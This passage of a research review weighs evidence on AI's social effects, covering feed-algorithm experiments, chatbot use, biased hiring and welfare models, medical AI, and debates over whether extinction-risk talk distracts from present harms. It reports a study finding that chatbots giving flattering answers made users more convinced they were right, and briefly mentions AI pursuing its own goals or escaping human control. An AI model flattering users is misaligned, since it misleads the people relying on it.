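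Unlike Piccardi and colleagues, who tested a ranking they had designed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the one X actually used in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts the users followed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people answered the final survey.

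About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Switching these participants to the algorithmic feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small shift compared with the ordinary differences between people. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Party loyalty, affective polarisation and wellbeing did not change detectably in either direction.

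### Do the effects last?

If a feed is part of people's surroundings, its effects should persist after people stop using the algorithm, because it will have changed whom they follow and what they are used to reading. Gauthier and colleagues' results partly fit this prediction, since people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not become less conservative.

Their explanation is that the algorithm introduces users to conservative activists, whom they choose to follow and continue to see after the algorithm is turned off. Participants who had switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow such accounts. In a small subsample, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

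It is less certain whether the change in opinion lasts. The people who lost the algorithm were not those who gained it during the study but a separate group who had already been using it. Removing it may have made no difference because it had never affected their opinions. The asymmetry between gaining and losing the algorithm remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they accept that the groups may differ in personality. A Nature Asia (2026) press summary describes effects that "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", but the experiment cannot establish this.

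The same explanation could account for an earlier null result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and found no effect on their political attitudes. That experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off.

The study also had a problem with its control group, which kept the ordinary feed at a time when Facebook's algorithm was unusually cautious. After the election, Facebook had temporarily changed the algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) showed that these measures reduced the misinformation that people with the ordinary feed saw. This makes the null result from the comparison with the chronological feed less reassuring, though it is not evidence that the usual algorithm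 does harm.

### Could a different ranking do better?

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest of these experiments, which ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The experiment compared five alternative feed rankings with the platforms' own among 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranking promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added news from a balanced set of credible outlets.

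Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one. General trust in other people rose slightly. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds more a day on X.

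These changes are small for six months of treatment, and only three of the ten main outcomes changed significantly. The survey before the inauguration received 3,739 responses, down from 16,823 at sign-up, although the researchers found no sign that people who left differed from those who stayed. The extension also didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the treatment was weaker than a change by the platform itself would be.

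The experiments give little support to the idea that feeds are the main reason Americans have come to dislike each other. In a review of the research, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) had already called it a misperception that social media is a primary cause of polarisation. But a small average effect can still matter politically when a company is able to apply it to millions of people at once. A five-point difference in opinion about a criminal investigation is not trivial, even if it appears only among people who had previously avoided the algorithm.

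### Chatbots

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users appear to be in distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million people. About 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

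The estimates show how many distressed people turn to a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot caused their distress. Some of these people may have been better off for having something to talk to. OpenAI chose the categories and counted the cases itself, and it warned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. Still, over a million possibly suicidal people talk to its chatbot each week, so the company has a lot of influence over how those conversations go.

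*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests cause and effect more directly, with a randomised trial. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to type or use one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. These differences had modest and mixed effects on loneliness and dependence.

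Time spent with the chatbot was more consistently related to the outcomes. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Every group also had a chatbot, so we can't tell from the trial whether having one makes people lonelier.

The causal evidence on flattery is better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers more highly. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation, so it isn't clear how many relationships suffered.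 The finding matters for the environment view because the other person in the conflict may never have used the chatbot.

More recent survey evidence is mixed. In the Elon University poll, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on language models for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Most were still generally positive about using the models, saying for example that AI had helped them learn new things.

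### Hiring and work

Mobley alleges that he received one rejection through Workday's software at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. The timing suggests that no person read the application, but the rejection could have come from a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required qualification, rather than from AI. Outsiders cannot tell which without the company's records. The possible scale is large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period at issue.

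Researchers who lack access to such records instead run audits, in which they change only the names on a set of CVs and see whether a model's ratings change. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) describes an audit of three language models using more than 500 CVs and a similar number of job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in 11%.

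In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An and colleagues (2025) had five commercial and open models score about 361,000 invented CVs. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models scored women higher than men, but Black men lower than white men. These differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by only about one to three percentage points.

The two audits' results on gender differ partly because the models did different tasks. Wilson and Caliskan's models matched CVs to a job description, while An and colleagues' gave each candidate a score. Developers have since replaced all these models with newer ones. It is therefore hard to generalize about whom AI discriminates against, and an employer who wants to know about a particular tool has to test it the way they use it.

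Automation can also help applicants. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, some of whom were randomly assigned to an interview with an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and more of the people hired through them were still in their jobs a month later.

Chatbots had no detectable effect on pay in their first years. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The data end in 2024, before most workplaces had AI agents.

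### Public services and medicine

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the clearest case of serious harm. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority chose which benefit claims to check using a risk model that learned from past cases. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores, and the officials who reviewed the claims were not told why it had selected them.

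The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many had to repay years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary committee called their treatment an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

The software was only part of the cause. Officials demanded full repayment even when a parent had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, and for years the courts upheld this. With a perfectly fair model, this policy would still have ruined families, though the harm would have been distributed differently.

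Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer system for checking welfare applications. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review investigation, describes how the city consulted experts, tested for bias and corrected the model when it wrongly flagged too many migrants. In a trial on real applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women, and the city abandoned it before it could harm people on a large scale.

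Medicine offers more precise measurements, because hospitals record what happens to their patients. Epic, a medical records software company, sold hundreds of US hospitals a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Epic later revised the model.

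The model can miss a case without harming the patient, because doctors can spot sepsis without an alert. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone died because of the model. They did show that a product can reach hundreds of hospitals before independent researchers publish a serious test of it.

Another medical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI and lost some of their skill. But the study was not randomised, and other things, such as the doctors' workload, may have changed at the same time.

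AI can also improve care. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that breast screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Anyone who wants governments to act on AI systems already in use has to account for such benefits, because a rule that delays a bad sepsis model could also delay a good screening tool.

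### Changes that affect everyone

A parent whom the tax authority wrongly accused of fraud can point to a letter, a debt and a decision. Investigators can ask whether the authority would have sent the same letter if the parent had a different nationality. Proof may be difficult, as Mobley's case shows, but investigators have a particular person and event to examine.

Changes to the surroundings that people share are much harder to prove. An experiment compares people who receive a treatment with people who don't, so it misses any effect that the treatment has on both groups. Suppose that politicians write angrier posts because an algorithm rewards anger. Everyone then lives with angrier politics, including people who use a chronological feed or have no account. A study comparing the algorithmic and chronological feeds could find no difference between their users even if the algorithm had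 made the whole country angrier.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their extension changed what each participant saw, but everyone who wrote posts was still writing for the platforms' own algorithms. They expect a platform-wide change to have larger benefits because journalists and politicians would adapt to it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and some users might leave if the new ranking made their experience worse.

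Asking people what they think others believe is one way to get closer to the shared effects. Researchers at Northwestern University gave 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that people whose feed favoured popular posts overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party, but didn't interact more with toxic posts. So a feed can mislead people about how hostile others are without making them more hostile. People who think everyone else is hostile may behave differently towards them, but the experiment didn't test this.

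Another approach is to randomise whole environments. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans, proposes to divide the users of a news feed among nine separate "worlds" with three different ranking rules. Clicks in one world would affect what other users see there, but not in the other worlds. This would let the researchers measure how early luck and popularity build on each other. The design is demanding because users in each world influence one another, so the researchers have nine worlds to compare instead of thousands of independent people.

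Most of the changes that worry people who hold the environment view can't be tested with such an experiment. Nobody can give half of a country's employers AI screening for ten years and keep the other half's labour market separate. Researchers can compare places that adopted a technology at different times, but those places usually differ in other ways. Evidence of social change is therefore likely to be weak whether the change is large or small, so weak evidence can't justify complacency or the claim that the damage is already known to be severe.

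## Does attention to future risks come at the expense of present harms?

Critics of the extinction debate say that well-documented harms from AI go unaddressed because voters, funders and legislators are occupied with future catastrophe. This claim, the distraction hypothesis, covers at least three ideas. Talk of catastrophe might make the public worry less about present harms, use up money and lawmakers' time, or benefit AI companies by drawing scrutiny away from their conduct. Each of these could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

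### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the popular version of the argument into a form that people can check. They drew on Nature's 2023 editorial and similar pieces. By existential risk they mean mainly the risk of human extinction. Slightly shortened, their version goes like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
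2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

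Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument that attention to future risks distracts from present harms, though they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, cleaning up training data to reduce bias might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so critics may doubt the paper's neutrality.

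Their reconstruction makes the argument harder to defend than necessary, because it lists four effects when a critic needs to show only one. They also rely partly on evidence that interest in present harms has held steady or grown. But almost every AI topic got more attention after ChatGPT, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the concern about future risks. That depends on what people would have read instead. Someone who read an article about extinction may have skipped one about hiring software, or one unrelated to AI.

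### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, three groups read five headlines with their opening lines, and a control group read none. The headlines were about existential risks for one group, immediate risks such as bias for another, and the benefits of AI for the third. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in subject. In the first and third experiments, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third, they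 rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not fall overall. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The third experiment found a smaller increase that could easily be chance. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

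One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they corrected for the likelihood that some effects would appear by luck. After the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They measured the same thing again in the larger third experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

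The experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on the public, though they don't rule out a small effect on how serious immediate harms seem. They are much weaker evidence about legislators or funders. Participants can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee can't give every bill a hearing and a foundation can't fund every applicant. A minister may also hear about extinction from advisers for years, whereas the participants read five headlines.

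Hoes and Gilardi also assigned participants the headlines they read, so their experiment couldn't measure how stories about extinction displace other stories on a real front page. Critics such as Nature's editors worry about this kind of displacement.

### Few people campaign about extinction

Talk of extinction does not seem to be absorbing the public's energy, since other concerns are more likely to move people to campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, so they couldn't rate everything highly. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last.

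A preference for the present over the future doesn't fully explain this. Messages about inequality and mental health also did badly, although both problems exist now, and one particularly unpopular message pulled down the mental health result. Messages about jobs did best, although much of the fear is about jobs that AI hasn't yet taken. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. It also relied on people's own reports of what would move them, and the researchers work for campaign and policy groups with an interest in which messages succeed.

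A British trial came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had sought funding for such experiments on Manifund. Its proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" in which many people are concerned but few participate. The group's trial in March 2026 randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms, according to the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

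The same essay contrasts the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town against a data centre. About 300 people joined the protest in London in February 2026. The petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest, so the contrast exaggerates the difference.

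People can still change their minds about extinction risk when they hear the case for it at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. But the attendees had chosen to come, and the survey measured beliefs rather than action. The survey also predates the resignation post of September 2026, which reached far more people than any lecture.

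So few people act on warnings of AI catastrophe that these warnings have probably not drawn many supporters away from campaigns against biased software. They could still influence people with power. With a team of three, the campaign group ControlAI used such warnings to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. Evidence about the public therefore can't settle whether legislators are distracted from present harms.

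### Money and lawmakers' time

Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year before. He distinguished between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, and said neither had happened. He thought the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

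Swoboda and colleagues rely on an early analysis from 2023 of whether people working on present harms had lost influence after the open letters. Google searches for AI ethics researchers and organisations had mostly held steady or risen, and the researchers were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years.

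This is weak evidence. The analysis covered only a few months, and foundations often take longer than that to change course. Searching for someone or following them is free. Searches about copyright rose over the period. In a statistical model, they would have risen more without the interest in extinction, but the model was too simple to establish this.

Private money spent on future risks would not always have gone to present harms otherwise. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, notes that much funding for AI safety research has come from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation. A donor who funds research on extinction takes nothing away from audits of hiring software if they would never have paid for those audits. Researchers are scarcer than money. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College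 Cork, argues that young researchers follow money and prestige into work on superintelligence instead of present harms. This is a more plausible way for future risks to draw attention from present harms than a fall in grants, though he gives no figures.

The two research communities can also waste each other's time. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways of dealing with the tension between AI safety and AI ethics: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and critical attempts to bridge the gap. Communities that coexist separately may compete for staff, but they spend little effort attacking each other.

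Both sides cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI when arguing about whether extinction risk distracts lawmakers from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the order dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement even though the extinction debate was at its height. O'Sullivan thinks it shows distraction, because its most forceful duties fell on developers of very large models. Both descriptions are fair, but nobody knows what the order would have contained without the extinction debate. The Trump administration later began dismantling the order.

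O'Sullivan's best example is Britain, where the government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, to work mainly on extreme risks. The government committed public money and technical staff to future capabilities, and some of those people could have worked on systems already in use. But this was a distraction only if the government would otherwise have spent the money on present harms, rather than on something unrelated to AI, such as roads.

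There is later and more systematic evidence from the United States. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read 18 reports by committees that US states had set up to study AI, nearly all published between 2023 and 2025. They recorded every risk each report mentioned and compared the results with a database of risks drawn from 65 documents, mostly research. The differences were large for some risks:

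| Risk | Share of state reports mentioning it | Share of comparison documents mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| AI performing worse for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

Most of these committees reported after the extinction statement of May 2023, and none of them mentioned an AI pursuing goals of its own. But the count gives a passing mention of bias the same weight as a whole chapter, and a committee that mentions discrimination may never spend money on preventing it. A better test would compare budgets and staff by type of risk over several years. Such figures are hard to find, so the claim about money remains largely untested.

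### Do the warnings serve the companies?

O'Sullivan mainly argues that warnings about superintelligence give power to the people building it, who he says are the ones warning loudest. When an executive says that AI might destroy humanity, and that a responsible company must therefore build it first, governments come to feel they need that executive. Building it first requires enormous investment and leaves the decisions to a few people. Meanwhile, it comes to seem petty to ask about the warehouse workers whose every movement Amazon's software monitors, or the people traumatised by labelling violent videos to train AI filters.

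He also finds the timing of the predictions convenient, because a date five to 20 years away is near enough to justify investment now and far enough off to postpone accountability. He accepts that thinkers about superintelligence have clarified real questions about control and long-term risk, but he objects to what happens to their ideas once companies and politicians adopt them.

O'Sullivan's main case study is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that profit prevailed as soon as it conflicted with the company's talk of saving humanity. That seems a fair reading, but it fits awkwardly with his larger claim. If the company's mission got in the way of its commercial interests, the mission was not simply a tool for advancing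 them.

The strongest reply is that warning of extinction is an odd way to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening voters and legislators is likely to bring more rules. AI companies also appear divided over laws on catastrophic risk. A political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group opposing it.

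O'Sullivan could answer that a company gains most by warning about AI in general terms and then opposing any law that would bind it. Some executives may well do this. But if supporting regulation and opposing it both count as evidence of the same strategy, it is hard to see what could count against the charge.

Companies can also dominate a policy discussion without talk of extinction. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's AI committee came from industry and three represented civic groups. Yet no state report in their study discussed AI pursuing its own goals. In Britain, AI companies and their allies have held more than 530 meetings at ministerial level. Lobbying is probably the first thing to examine for anyone worried about who has ministers' attention.

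The warnings can be true even if companies profit from them, just as house fires are a real danger even though smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of them. Suspicion of AI companies can also unite people worried about present harms with those worried about future risks. In *We are fighting a shared battle*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argues that both groups should worry chiefly about the same companies. O'Sullivan's argument is a good reason to distrust executives as the main spokesmen on future risk, but it includes no estimate of the risk's size.

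### How seriously to take an unlikely catastrophe

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) returned to the Nature editorial that he and Connelly had criticised the year before. His title is a slogan for a basic rule of risk management: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which is more than enough to justify an investigation.

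Price uses the space shuttle Challenger as an example of ignoring the rule. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the whole species.

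Price concludes that people who want to set the risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof. Nature's editors dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", although some came from leading computer scientists. Price thinks the editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

An obvious objection is that a sufficiently terrifying story could then stop any project, however unlikely the story is. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that decision-makers should consider the expertise of the people giving the warning. This answer works only if experts can estimate such probabilities reasonably well, which is much harder for a new technology than for a rubber seal.

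Price's rule is a convincing reason to investigate, but it doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, because warnings about extinction could deserve attention and still take it from present harms. The rule also doesn't determine how many resources the risk should get. A regulator could agree that the risk needs serious study, assign ten people to it and send the next hundred to inspect hiring software, since the rule can't be used to estimate how much good an eleventh person would do.

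### Have present harms crowded out preparation?

People who fear a catastrophe sometimes make the opposite complaint, that talk of present harms distracts from the larger danger. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an advocate of stricter regulation estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. This is one person's guess, but the state reports are consistent with it.

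Newsom's veto looks like a clearer case, since he objected partly because the bill overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models. But he also worried that it would burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation, so he may have been protecting the industry as much as the people harmed by smaller models.

Experiments don't yet show how hearing about immediate risks affects concern about existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants headlines about immediate risks and plotted their average ratings, but the article estimates only the effects of the existential headlines. The effect may not be the same in both directions. Someone who learns that AI might kill everyone may also believe that it discriminates, while someone who hears mainly about discrimination may conclude that better training data would solve the problem.

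The state reports show that committees neglected catastrophic risks, but not that they did so because they focused on present harms. Some committees may have considered weapons and rogue AI a federal matter. The reports also said little about several problems that concern critics of today's AI. Only 16% mentioned environmental harm, and 16% mentioned the concentration of power, compared with 41% of the documents in the database for the latter.

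Migineishvili and colleagues scored how fully each committee's report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and government services, and the benefits scored much higher. For agriculture, no committee mentioned any risk. Eleven of the 18 committees had economic growth among their aims, and a state hoping to attract AI businesses has a reason to say little about both present harms, such as biased software, and future risks, such as systems that escape human control.

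## How well can future capabilities and their effects be foreseen?

A state committee preparing for more capable AI would need to forecast both what AI systems will be able to do and what people will do with them. The first forecast can be right even if the second is wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. Hospitals did adopt the technology, and the Mayo Clinic in the United States now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. But it also employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect, and Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

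### Lazar's case for looking ahead

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), Seth Lazar defends trying to look ahead but accepts much of what critics say. He agrees that people are poor at predicting complex social change, and that those who write about AI often fall into technological determinism, which means inferring a technology's effects from its internal properties alone and ignoring the people and institutions around it. He thinks much of the theory of extinction risk from AI makes this mistake.

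He nevertheless holds that anticipation is especially called for when four conditions are met:

1. The technology is progressing rapidly.
2. Little time may pass between a research discovery and its use across society.
3. The best and worst possible outcomes are far apart.
4. People have some means of influencing the outcome beforehand.

Lazar thinks AI clearly meets the first and third conditions, and meets the fourth better than most technologies do. An ethicist can advise on whether research into human cloning should go ahead but can't change how cloning works. The designers of an AI agent, by contrast, choose how secure and trustworthy to make it. Lazar admits that the condition about the gap between discovery and use is contentious.

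These conditions show that foresight about AI would be valuable, but not that it is possible. To argue that it is, Lazar relies on the "technological horizon", his term for the range of futures that can be reasonably understood from present AI and institutions. If forecasters let the institutions vary too, they have to invent a whole society as well as a machine. If they imagine a purely hypothetical machine, few rules constrain their guesses, and nobody can adjust a system unconnected to any existing one.

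Within the horizon, Lazar asks which features of a plausible system would make which outcomes likelier, given existing institutions, rather than trying to predict how everything will turn out. He doesn't need to decide, for example, whether AI agents will stall for years because they are unreliable, learn to use a computer as well as a competent person, or far exceed people. He notes that capable agents can carry out a long series of tasks for someone without supervision, and that a few platform companies dominate the economy. Together these suggest that agents would tend to concentrate power further. He presents this as a hazard that designers and regulators can work against, not as inevitable.

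The method avoids the wildest predictions, but a legislator given ten hazards still doesn't know which to deal with first, because Lazar's question doesn't establish how likely each one is or how bad it would be. It would help a little to follow Chatham House, a British policy institute, which recommends flagging each assumption behind a policy and working out what happens if it is false. A government that assumes steady growth in AI performance, for instance, should consider what its policy would lead to if performance levelled off.

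Lazar's hardest case is transformative AI, which he defines as AI that rapidly and radically changes nearly every sector of society and has unprecedented capabilities that are difficult to anticipate in detail. In his view, whether it falls within the horizon of what can be foreseen depends on whether it will come from systems similar to today's and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when it arrives. He thinks both conditions will hold, but allows that reasonable experts disagree.

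If transformative AI arrives soon, the second answer is fairly safe, since the courts, companies and governments of 2028 will mostly be those of 2026. But transformative AI would, by definition, change them before long. Lazar recognises this and says we would then have to trace how each change leads to the next. That may be worth attempting, but it is much closer to the all-things-considered prediction he set out to avoid.

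### Did early warnings reduce biased decisions?

Lazar's main example of successful anticipation is research on biased decision systems. He says discriminatory algorithms have done less harm than a reader of that research might have feared. He credits the researchers, who showed that carelessly built systems would be biased, proposed remedies and campaigned against the systems that couldn't be fixed.

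Some cases already discussed fit this account. Amsterdam's officials, who knew that welfare models had gone wrong elsewhere, tested theirs for bias and stopped in time. The Dutch tax authority had not tested its system for bias.

But Lazar's claim is causal, and he gives no measure of how much harm there was or how much there would have been without the warnings. The harm may look smaller than it was because some of it went unrecorded, since applicants rarely know that software screened them. If the harm was small, the reason may instead be that employers adopted the software more slowly than researchers expected, or that the researchers overestimated the danger.

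To show that the warnings worked, someone would need to compare products that researchers had publicly criticised with similar products they had not, both before and after the criticism. If the criticised products improved much more, that would be good evidence. It would also help to know what the companies changed and when, since they might have fixed a fault anyway to please their customers. Better scores on a test for bias would not be enough, because the claim is about people who were refused jobs, loans or benefits.

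It's also debatable whether this was anticipation, because lenders and employers were already using AI when Crawford and Calo complained of a blind spot in 2016. Lazar himself says the researchers intervened beforehand "or at least early". The example may therefore be better evidence for responding quickly to the first signs of harm than for reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

### "If" and "then"

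The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a well-known objection to such reasoning in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology. Suppose an ethicist writes that if implants could connect brains to computers, then society would have to decide who may have one. The first half is only a supposition, but Nordmann argued that by the second half people are treating the implants as on their way and in need of a response now. He regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource, and thought such speculation wasted it on remote possibilities at the expense of problems that technology was already causing.

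If a catastrophe requires three developments, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a probability of 12.5%. Someone who spends an hour reading about the last step may think the catastrophe is much more likely than that.

Lazar replies that a conditional projection can't contribute to hype, because its author hasn't said that the condition will be met. He also thinks that whether future risks distract from present ones is an empirical question, and the experiments on public concern give him limited support. He sets his horizon to exclude the most remote suppositions. This answers Nordmann only in part, because a minister or a journalist can still drop the "if" that a careful author has stated.

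*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election. It is still unclear whether they can answer conditional questions, such as how that party's victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Lazar's questions are also conditional, which makes the answers hard to check. If the condition is never met, nobody finds out whether the answer was right, and if it is met, one can see what followed but not what would have happened otherwise.

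Nordmann's objection is strongest where the "if" rarely comes true. The accuracy of past forecasts of AI capabilities therefore matters, as does the usual delay between a new capability and its effects.

### How long from a new model to its effects?

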